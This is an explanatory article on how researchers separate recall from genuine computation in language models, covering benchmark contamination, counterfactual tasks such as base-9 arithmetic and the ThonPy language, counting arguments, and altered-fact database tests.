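# Using altered data to tell recall from computation in language models

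## What separates recalling an answer from computing it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one piece at a time. Asked for 27 + 62, it will almost certainly reply 89, but the reply alone doesn't show how it got there. It may have stored the answer from training text that contained that sum, or it may have learned some way of adding numbers. The same uncertainty applies to correct answers to exam questions, logic puzzles and programming problems, and it matters because a stored answer doesn't help with a question that nobody has written down before. Researchers try to resolve this uncertainty by altering either the question or the training text, then checking whether the model's answers look more like recall or more like computation.

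### Training, loss and the probability of an answer

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Text enters as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits, and at every position the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a "base model". Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.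 Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs, such as correct solutions to maths problems, and penalizes others.

Loss measures how badly a model's predictions fit the text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. Averaging over a long text gives the pretraining loss, and raising *e* to that average gives the perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this measure for comparing developers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it reflects the raw pretrained model's ability to compress text and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss alone does not distinguish recall from computation,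 because a memorized page and a page the model could have worked out both lower it.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model splits 89 into two tokens and gives 0.9 to the "8" and then 0.95 to the "9", the answer has a probability of about 0.86. This probability is a finer measure than right or wrong, since training can raise the correct answer from 1 percent to 20 percent while the model still prints the wrong one. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of this probability instead of accuracy because its method needs a quantity that varies smoothly.

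Models can also write out intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. When one of the models that Ruis and colleagues studied was given (7 − 4) * 7 and told to think step by step, it first wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 * 7 = 21. These steps are text, so a model could in principle retrieve them just as it could retrieve the answer, even though they look like computation.

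### Contamination

The standard way to avoid mistaking memory for skill in machine learning is to split the examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which researchers use only to score it. This works as long as the two sets stay separate, which is easiest with private text. For instance, OpenAI measures the loss of its base models on material from its own codebase, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes as a fixed held-out dataset.

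A benchmark is a published set of questions with an agreed way of scoring them. Public benchmarks sit on the same web from which developers collect training text, so test items, or close variants of them, can end up in the training data. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the problems with solutions, fine-tuning sets include questions that resemble the benchmark's, and developers sometimes add the items on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

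*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much training on benchmark data can raise scores. A small model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks. The same model fine-tuned instead on 15,000 clean samples averaged 42.5 percent.

Developers try to delete copies of test items from training data, but reworded versions are hard to filter out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item word for word, from semantic duplicates, which pose the same underlying problem in other words, so that learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the test item. They searched only 1 percent of the pretraining text and all of the later training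 data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original and paraphrased test items across 47 released models and found that contamination mostly raises all the scores together and rarely changes the ranking. The rankings are therefore usually still useful for choosing between models, but they don't show whether a particular score of 90 percent reflects calculation, since contamination can inflate a score without changing the model's rank.

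Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data that included semantic duplicates of some test items, at about the rate they had estimated for real corpora, 4 in 10,000. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose by 10 to 11 points on items that had no duplicate in the data. In their other experiments, scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, though Olmo 3 scored near chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, so the flat score there is weak evidence that the gain didn't transfer. Retrieving a stored answer cannot explain a gain on items without duplicates, and a general skill ought to have improved scores on related benchmarks too. The models seem to have learned something broader than stored answers but narrower than a general skill.

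### Three hypotheses and one sum

The familiar contrast between memory and reasoning has no room for that middle case. It is better to work with three hypotheses:

- **Recall**: the model produces an answer by retrieving a stored answer or a close precedent from training.
- **Narrow procedure**: the model carries out a computation that works on new inputs, but only under the usual conditions.
- **General procedure**: the model carries out a computation that still works when one of those conditions changes.

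A task's usual, or default, conditions are the rules or settings that most training text assumes, such as base 10 for arithmetic.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, make the difference exact by writing a task as a function *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*), where *x* is the input and *w* stands for the conditions. For addition, *x* is the pair of numbers and *w* includes the base. Recall amounts to a list of training inputs with their answers. A narrow procedure computes an answer for any *x*, but only under the default *w*. A general procedure also takes *w* as an input. The paper calls a task counterfactual if it changes *w* but keeps the method of solution.

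In base 10, the earlier example, 27 + 62, needs no carrying. The right-hand column is 7 + 2 = 9 and the left-hand column is 2 + 6 = 8, so the sum is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, reaches nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, is also nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again, which gives 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 25 + 56 = 81, which is 9 × 9 and therefore 100 in base 9.

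Here is what each hypothesis predicts for this sum in both bases and for a longer base-10 sum that probably appears in very few documents, if any.

| Hypothesis | Common sum: 27 + 62, base 10 | Rare sum: 4,718 + 2,956, base 10 | Changed rule: 27 + 62, base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 89 (right) | Usually wrong, perhaps the answer to a similar sum | 89 (wrong), unless the base-9 sum was in the training text |
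| Narrow procedure | 89 (right) | 7,674 (right), apart from slips | 89 (wrong) |
| General procedure | 89 (right) | 7,674 (right), apart from slips | 100 (right), apart from slips |

A common sum can't distinguish recall from computation, because every hypothesis predicts that the model will get it right. A rare sum is a better test, and there is early evidence that models are less accurate on rare terms. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, took GPT-style models with a public pretraining corpus and compared their accuracy on numerical questions with how often the terms in each question occurred in that corpus. In some cases the models were more than 70 percentage points more accurate on the most frequent tenth of terms than on the least frequent tenth. Recall would produce such a gap, but so would a learned procedure that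 handles familiar numbers well and unfamiliar ones badly. A number can also be common in a corpus that never contains the particular sum being tested.

The base-9 column is the easiest to misread. An answer of 89 is strong evidence that the model isn't using a general procedure, because base 9 has no digit 9. But it doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or used a narrow procedure, since both lead to 89. Wu and colleagues changed the default conditions of eleven tasks. Their title suggests two options, reasoning or reciting, but their abstract is more careful and describes "narrow, non-transferable procedures", which are neither. The evidence against a general procedure also depends on the base-9 sum being about as hard as the base-10 one and on the model having understood the instruction. To test that understanding, such studies add a comprehension check, a simpler question about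 the changed condition.

Correct answers in the new base also need careful interpretation. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints sample answers to 66 + 50 in base 7. One response adds column by column, getting eleven in the left-hand column, which is 14 in base 7, for a total of 146. Another converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them in base 10 to get 83, and converts back to 146. Both are right, and both count as general procedures in the sense used here because the whole computation still works when the base changes, though the second response does the addition itself in base 10. A third response refers to base 7 throughout but gives 116, the base-10 answer to 66 + 50.

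### Counting the possible sums

A change of base cannot separate recall from a narrow procedure, but counting the possible sums helps considerably. There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs, and a web-scale corpus could easily contain most of those sums. The 9,000 four-digit numbers make 81 million ordered pairs. A large model has billions of weights and could store that many answers, which would fit in well under a gigabyte. But a model cannot recall the answer to a sum that never appeared in its training text, and people are unlikely to have written out more than a small part of those 81 million. A lookup table is therefore a plausible explanation for two-digit addition but a poor one for a model that gets most four-digit sums right.

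*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a direct check on whether the model could have memorized three-digit sums, of which there are 810,000. The researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 test sums and found 17, or 0.8 percent. GPT-3 answered 80.2 percent correctly, about 1,600 sums. The search covered only two forms, "A + B =" and "A plus B", so it would have missed sums laid out in columns. String matching caught little in the study by Spiesberger and colleagues, so this objection deserves some weight. Still, for recall to explain the correct answers, the search would have to have missed more than ninety sums for every one it found. The paper also notes that GPT-3 often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, an unlikely mistake if it were recalling stored answers.

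The argument is older than these models. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese holds a conversation in it by following a rulebook. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) replaces the conversation with a simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. There are about 10<sup>200</sup> possible lists of such numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no book could store an answer for each one, and any book that works has to contain a method of adding. Levesque also concludes that the behavior requires genuine mental qualities, a much more contentious claim that the counting argument does not depend on.

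A model can compute an answer and still get it wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made some errors at 20 digits. There are roughly 8 × 10<sup>39</sup> pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the models cannot have recalled the many correct answers they gave at that length. Most of the errors looked like failed carries or misaligned digits. A procedure that gets one carry in a hundred wrong will fail more often on long sums than on short ones, so a decline in accuracy with length is not by itself a sign of recall.

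Counting also has limits. It rules out a memorized table of whole sums, but not a table of parts. A child who adds in columns, for example, has memorized the hundred sums of two single digits and combines them by a rule. A model may also do something that is neither lookup nor the textbook algorithm. It may recall 27 + 62 but compute 4,718 + 2,956, so it is risky to apply one hypothesis to the whole model. Counting can't show that a procedure is general either, because a narrow one that works only in base 10 would still get long base-10 sums right. That is the reason to combine counting with the change of base. If a model adds long numbers in base 10 and understands what base 9 is, but still answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9, it is probably using a narrow procedure rather than stored sums or a general procedure, though it may have a general one that it doesn't use here.

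### Where researchers can alter the data

- **The question.** Researchers leave the trained model as it is and change a rule, a fact or the notation in the prompt.
- **The fine-tuning set.** They take a pretrained model and continue its training on examples that they have altered on purpose, such as false sums.
- **The pretraining corpus.** They train a new model from scratch on text in which chosen examples are wrong, contradict one another or are missing.

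## Changing the rule in the prompt

Researchers can change the question without access to a model's weights or training text, so they can use this method on any model that accepts a prompt. Several later studies take their tasks or their argument from Wu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM-2. These were leading models in early 2023 but are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, though researchers still use the study's design.

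### The design

Wu and colleagues call the conditions *w* of a task its "world". Their prompts have two parts. One states the task *f* and the input *x*, and the other describes the world, for example by saying that all numbers are in base 9. The model's own version of the task is then

*h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) = the answer *y* that maximizes P(*y* | prompt for *f* and *x*, prompt for *w*).

An ordinary test keeps *w* at its default and draws new inputs. A counterfactual test changes *w* and compares the model's accuracy in the two worlds. If accuracy drops and the two versions are about equally hard, the authors attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that what the model learned fits the default conditions too closely to carry over. They only require the changed world to be less common than the default, so base-9 addition qualifies even though it is in textbooks.

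"Counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the study of causation. It means taking something that happened, inferring the hidden circumstances behind it, and working out what would have happened in those same circumstances if one thing had been different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) therefore classifies the change of base as an intervention rather than a counterfactual, because the model sets the base to 9 and computes, with no hidden state to infer. On word problems written in both forms, GPT-4o got 93.1 percent of the interventional ones right and 68.6 percent of the counterfactual ones. A change of base tests only whether a model can follow a stated rule, but that is enough to tell a narrow procedure from a general one.

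### The eleven tasks

Here are GPT-4's scores, in percent. The prompt included "Let's think step by step" for every task except code generation. A range means the researchers tried several changes.

| Task | What changed | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90.0–100 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
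| Writing a program | Positions count from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | Same check as above |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing an object with code | Flipped or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87.0–99.0 |
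| Guitar chords | Tuning of one or two strings | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse under the changed rule on every task. How much each drop means depends on the details of the task, and four of the tasks are described below.

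The researchers drew 1,000 random two-digit addition problems for each base. In the unusual bases they kept only problems whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the base would score zero. GPT-4 got 74.0 percent right in base 16, 60.2 in base 8, 56.5 in base 11 and 38.6 in base 9. None of the other models got more than a third right in any of these bases.

In bases 8 and 9, the filter leaves only sums that involve a carry, because without one the answer is the same as in base 10. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve no carry, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4 missed only 1.8 percent of the base-10 sums, so even if every miss was on a sum with a carry, it got more than 97 percent of those right.

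**Programming.** Python counts positions in a list or a string from 0. The researchers invented a language, ThonPy, that counts from 1 and otherwise matches Python. The expression "qrstu"[4] picks out "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. Subtracting 1 from every index doesn't reliably translate ThonPy into Python, because dictionaries, which look items up by label, work the same in both. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The main scores cover only the 113 test cases for predicting output and the 53 exercises for writing code where the two conventions lead to different results. On those exercises, GPT-4's success rate in ThonPy was 40.5 percent with one try and 64.9 percent with ten, so it could often write a correct program even when its first try failed.

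In the chess test, the model had to judge whether the opening moves of a game were legal. White can normally open by moving a knight from g1 to f3, but if knights and bishops swap places, the knights start on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3 in one move. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in the ordinary setup and half only in the changed one. A model that ignored the swap but otherwise judged as well as GPT-4 did in ordinary chess would get about 12 percent right. GPT-4 got 53.6 percent, close to chance. It seems to have registered the change, rather than simply applying the old rules, but could not work out the consequences.

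**Guitar chords.** The task was to give the finger position on each string for a given chord. The usual tuning, from the lowest string up, is E, A, D, G, B, E. Many guitarists also use "drop D", which lowers the bottom string to D. To get the same note from that string, a player only has to press it two frets higher. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 42.5 percent in the usual tuning to 25.8 percent in drop D, and to 10.0 percent when the researchers retuned two strings. This is weaker evidence than the addition result, because a model that gets most chords wrong in the usual tuning has no reliable procedure to carry over to a new one.

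### Did the model understand the new rule?

To check comprehension in arithmetic, Wu and colleagues asked the model which number comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has misunderstood or ignored the base. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start, and for guitar, the first three notes on each string.

GPT-4 scored 90.0 percent on the check for base 9, but only half of the 200 questions could show whether it understood the base. Those questions involved a number ending in the base's highest digit. The rest involved numbers ending in 0, and the number after 20 is 21 in any of these bases, so a model that treated everything as base 10 would score 50 percent. Claude scored 47.5 and PaLM-2 scored 53.5. Neither showed any sign of understanding base 9, so we can learn little about how they add from their failure to add in it. If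 all of GPT-4's errors fell on the informative half, it got 80 percent of that half right, which is still about twice its score on the sums. Misunderstanding the base can therefore explain only part of its gap.

The programming check has a similar problem. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 got 94.1 percent of the simple questions right in Python and 25.9 percent in ThonPy. Wu and colleagues count such a drop as further evidence of overfitting. It may well be, but the drop shows that the model failed to take in the rule, and doesn't show whether it could have applied the rule after taking it in. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the ThonPy check requires the model to run small pieces of code, so a model could understand the rule and still fail.

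When the check is a separate question, a model might pass it by counting correctly in base 9 but stop using base 9 in the middle of a sum. The task about objects in a room avoids this problem by putting the check and the task in one answer. The prompt gives each object's side of the room and a pair of coordinates for each compass direction. The model must write the coordinates of the directions and the positions of three objects. When the researchers turned the compass by 180 degrees, GPT-4 wrote the new directions correctly in all 100 rooms but placed all three objects correctly in only 9. Guessing would give about 17. The below-chance score suggests that GPT-4 often placed the objects by the usual directions just after writing the new ones, which I think is the clearest case of a narrow procedure in the study.

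### How common the changed rule is

When the models answered without writing out steps, all four did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8, 23.4 percent in base 9 and 100 percent in base 10. The same pattern appears elsewhere in the study. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop D, a common one. PaLM-2 located objects better with north and south swapped (95 percent) than with the usual directions (84 percent), possibly because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis.

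Wu and colleagues describe this as a memorization-like effect. It could come from stored answers to whole sums, from stored sums of single digits in the familiar bases, or from more practice at choosing the right method, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. On two-digit sums, GPT-4 scored 17.5 points higher in base 16 than in base 11, but on four-digit sums its scores were nearly equal, at 9.1 and 8.9 percent. If GPT-4 had a practiced procedure for base 16, it should have kept some of that lead, so it may only have been familiar with short hexadecimal numbers. On four-digit sums in base 8, however, it still scored higher than in base 9, by 24.0 percent to 14.6.

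Scores under the usual and the changed rule also rose and fell together. In the card game SET, players look for three cards that match according to certain rules. When given two of the cards, GPT-4 found the third every time under the usual rule and 61 percent of the time under the changed one. It scored 24 and 6 percent when given one card, and 15 and 3 percent when given none. The authors conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that ordinary benchmarks remain a useful guide to performance under changed rules. The correlation is weaker evidence that a model uses the same procedure under both rules, since a hard problem is likely to be hard by any method. One exception to the correlation was locating objects with the step-by-step prompt, where GPT-4 was the best model under the usual directions but its score fell the most when they changed.

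### What worked examples add

Wu and colleagues next put worked examples into the prompt, each showing how to add two numbers column by column in the base being tested. Here is GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums, in percent.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
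| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A single example nearly closed the gap in base 8. Base 8 has 64 pairs of digits, and one two-digit sum shows the answers for only two of them, so GPT-4 must already have known the rest or been able to work them out. The example mostly got it to use a method it already had. Its score of 60.2 percent without examples therefore understated what it could do, and the same may be true of other low scores in the study.

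The paper reports that the gains level off towards 16 examples and concludes that more examples are unlikely to remove the gap. The base 9 results fit this, since going from 8 examples to 16 added only 2.6 points. In bases 11 and 16 the same increase added 7.3 and 5.2 points, so the table doesn't show where accuracy in those bases would level off. A single example made GPT-4 worse in these two bases, perhaps because they use letters as digits.

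Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, tested the same kind of sums, with two to four digits, and found that 81 percent of the errors in base 16 came from a false rule for a single step, such as a wrong sum of two digits. They then had the model state a rule at every step while it solved practice problems, and kept the rules that came up often enough and usually led to correct answers. With these rules in the prompt, GPT-4's average accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 rose from 57.4 to 78.4 percent. Both figures come from prompts that also contained five worked examples. GPT-4 scored 99.1 percent in base 10 with such examples.

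GPT-4 could often follow the column method in another base, but it filled in the wrong digits because its single-digit sums were reliable only in base 10. The list of rules didn't fix everything. Accuracy on four-digit sums in base 11 stayed at 46.2 percent, though that figure comes from only 26 sums.

### Does a slow decline mean memorization?

GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2 percent on two-digit sums to 87.1 percent on three-digit sums and 83.4 percent on four-digit sums. In base 16, it fell from 74.0 percent to 33.2 percent and then 9.1 percent. Wu and colleagues take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, because longer sums should make an answer harder to compute but not much harder to recall.

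The counting argument makes this unlikely for the four-digit sums, since GPT-4 got more than 80% of them right. Memorization should also produce the opposite pattern, with high accuracy on short sums, which training text covers well, and a sharp drop on long ones.

A practiced procedure explains the slow decline better. Suppose a model gets each column right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its accuracy on *n* columns is then *p<sup>n</sup>*. With *p* = 0.98, accuracy falls only from 96 percent on two columns to 92 on four. With the same procedure but *p* = 0.7, it falls from 49 to 24. GPT-4's results in base 9 happen to fit this well. Its score of 38.6 percent on two digits implies a *p* of about 0.62, which predicts 15 percent on four digits, and it scored 14.6. The fit is poor in base 16, where the same calculation predicts 55 percent on four digits and GPT-4 scored 9,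 so errors were not independent or longer sums caused other trouble. The calculation is too simple to explain all the results, but it shows that a slow decline doesn't require memorized sums.

Models may still be recalling the answers to two-digit sums. When the prompt asked for steps, PaLM-2's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.7 to 82.2 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorized answers it cannot derive, or that the request for steps makes an easy problem look harder than it is.

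### Is the changed task simply harder?

Wu and colleagues tried to make the two versions equally hard, but they concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer than in base 10. People might also do worse in base 9 if they had to hurry, though Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would manage given enough time. They also note that the gap between GPT-4's performance on the two versions remained substantial even when it was given worked examples.

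The scores in bases 8 and 9 are better evidence against this objection. Without written steps, GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8 and 23.4 percent in base 9. If smaller bases were harder because they need more carries and longer answers, base 8 would have the lower score. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the base 8 score is so much higher, but the greater use of base 8 in computing does. Difficulty may still account for part of the gap between base 10 and the other bases.

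Two-step methods are a more serious problem. A musician who has to name a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may recall it in C major and then transpose it, which takes two steps where the original question took one. In arithmetic, a model can convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back, for a total of four operations. If it got each operation right 90 percent of the time, it would get only about 66 percent of the sums right, even though its method works in every base.

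For melodies, Wu and colleagues reply that the model could use either method, and that relying on the two-step one may itself indicate overfitting to the usual key. This is a reasonable answer to whether the model favors the default conditions, but not to whether it has a general procedure, because converting and converting back is a general procedure. A model using it can still score low, since the procedure has many steps and each can go wrong. But converting from base 8 takes about as much work as converting from base 9, so the difficulty of conversion doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base 8.

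Changed rules that occur in training text cause the opposite error. A model may have seen many base-16 sums, drop-D chord charts or programs in languages that count from 1, so a good score could reflect recall or a second narrow procedure learned for that rule. "Reasoning or Reciting?" acknowledges this and notes that the gap could be larger for conditions a model has never seen. In the drawing task, a model could also take a shortcut by drawing a house in the usual way and calling a ready-made function to turn it upside down, so the prompt forbids such functions.

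### Results from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the eleven tasks on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap persists in them. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the arithmetic problems with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*. But the scores from the first stage of their study measure how well a model picks out the variables in a problem, so they can't be compared with accuracy on the sums.

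*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent set of results on arithmetic in a base other than 10. The study tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. The base-7 prompts stated the rule for carrying. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. An average of 40 percent of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts, a larger share than in base-10 multiplication or base-7 addition.

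Some of that 40 percent may come from unfinished attempts. The researchers limited each attempt to 10,240 tokens, and attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391, so many probably reached the limit. Solving a problem once in 32 attempts is also much easier than solving it reliably. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, got 8 percent of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt and 98 percent within 32.

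*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* offers one reason for such unreliability. The researchers gave the addition prompt from 2023 to small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The models mostly did the calculation without checking it. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with a word such as "Okay", the models went back over their steps more often, and performance improved by up to 60 percent. Both answers to 66 + 50 in base 7 quoted earlier came from one of these models, which got the sum wrong when it chose its own opening and right when it had to start with "Okay". Since changing the opening word can't teach a model base 7, at least some of the gap in these models comes from failing to use a general procedure that they have.

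Small models still struggle with other kinds of changed rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports results for two models trained with reinforcement learning. On problems whose rules contradict familiar facts, the model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the model with 3 billion fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. The paper attributes the drop to reciting memorized knowledge, but a procedure that works only under the familiar rules would lead to the same drop.

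The wrong answers would help settle such cases. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) prints a model's attempt at 411 + 421200 in base 5. The correct answer is 422111, and the model gave 422211. Base-10 addition would have given 421611, so the model carried as base 5 requires but got one digit wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't distinguish this slip from an answer in the wrong base. The arithmetic tables from 2023 give only accuracy, so they don't show how many of GPT-4's wrong answers in base 9 were correct sums in base 10.

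## Changing familiar facts while the reasoning stays the same

When researchers change a rule such as the number base, they also change the calculation, and a model may fail because the new calculation is harder. They can avoid this by keeping the question and the method the same and changing only the facts in the prompt. The new facts contradict what the model learned in training, so the answer it remembers is now wrong. If the model gives that answer anyway, the error suggests that it recalled the answer instead of working it out from the prompt. An accuracy score alone does not distinguish this error from others.

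### A small example

Suppose a prompt contains these two tables and asks which currency people use in Kyoto.

| City | Country |
|---|---|
| Kyoto | Brazil |
| Recife | Norway |
| Bergen | India |
| Mumbai | Japan |

| Country | Currency |
|---|---|
| Japan | rupee |
| Brazil | krone |
| Norway | yen |
| India | real |

To name the currency used in a city, a model has to find the city's country and then that country's currency, whether the facts it is given are true or false. Suppose the prompt contains one table that puts Kyoto in Brazil and a second that lists the krone as Brazil's currency and the rupee as Japan's. The correct answer for Kyoto is then the krone. A model that ignored both tables would answer the yen. If it used the first table but remembered Brazil's actual currency, it would answer the real. If it remembered that Kyoto is in Japan but used the second table, it would answer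 the rupee. Each wrong answer indicates where the model used a remembered fact instead of the one in the prompt.

The same tables cannot separate recall from computation in a question about Mumbai. They put Mumbai in Japan and give Japan the rupee, so the remembered answer is still correct. A model that picked one of the four currencies at random would answer yen a quarter of the time, so researchers can attribute such answers to memory only if they are more common than that.

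### Altered databases

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, applied this design to a public football database of players, clubs, countries, games and transfers. They made a second version with the same columns, identifiers and links between tables, but swapped values such as capitals, stadiums and citizenships among the entries, so every replacement was a real value in the wrong place. They also shifted dates of birth and heights slightly, but left the records of transfers and games unchanged.

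They then wrote 214 question templates and filled in each template once from each database. The 61 questions at Level 1 require reading one row of one table. The 79 at Level 2 require following a link between tables, as in the Kyoto example. For the 74 at Level 3, the model must first work out which rows matter, for instance by finding a player's latest transfer before a given date, and may then have to count or compare. They told the model to use only the tables, without mentioning that the tables might be false, and asked for a short answer with a brief explanation.

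GPT-5.4-Mini answered every Level 1 question correctly with both databases. With the altered database, its accuracy fell from 94.94 to 84.81 percent at Level 2 and from 77.03 to 58.11 percent at Level 3. The gap grew from 0 at Level 1 to 10.13 points (8 questions) at Level 2 and 18.92 points (14 questions) at Level 3. Here are the gaps for five of the ten models, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
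|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0 | 10.13 | 18.92 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.64 | 6.33 | 5.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.64 | 20.25 | 10.81 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | −1.64 | 20.26 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.67 | 43.04 | 9.46 |

Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge more often as the reasoning gets harder. Their full results support this less well than those for GPT-5.4-Mini alone, which was the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at both steps. In six of the others, the gap was largest at Level 2. Wang and Liu point out that weaker models already did badly on the original Level 3 questions, which left less room for a drop. But Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite got 94.59 percent of them right and still lost only 5.40 points. Another possible reason is that Level 3 questions rely more on transfer dates and counts, which are the same in both databases, so fewer answers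 may depend on an altered fact.

### Do the wrong answers match the remembered ones?

A drop in accuracy on the altered database has several possible explanations. Memory and the tables agree in the original database, so some correct answers may come from memory. A model that cannot follow links between tables could do well on the original database and badly on the altered one. So could a model that follows the links correctly but uses a remembered fact at one step. Odd-looking data might also cause mistakes that have nothing to do with memory.

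Comparing the wrong answers with the original database would at least separate the last explanation from the other two. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations for answers that had changed and found many that appealed to real-world knowledge, but they don't report a count. They leave the full comparison to future work, along with a test of which facts the models can recall without the tables. The recall test matters because a fact the model never learned, such as which foot an obscure player prefers, can't have caused its error.

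*Rethinking RL Evaluation* reports a few wrong answers that do match the ordinary ones. Two models trained with reinforcement learning scored far lower on altered problems than on ordinary ones. The problems change stated rules rather than facts, but a wrong answer can still be compared with the ordinary one. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the model had to evaluate (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) at *x* = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model gave 1, the ordinary answer. In another, the model had to find the number of divisors by adding certain numbers that are normally multiplied. For 12, it gave the usual 6 instead of 5.

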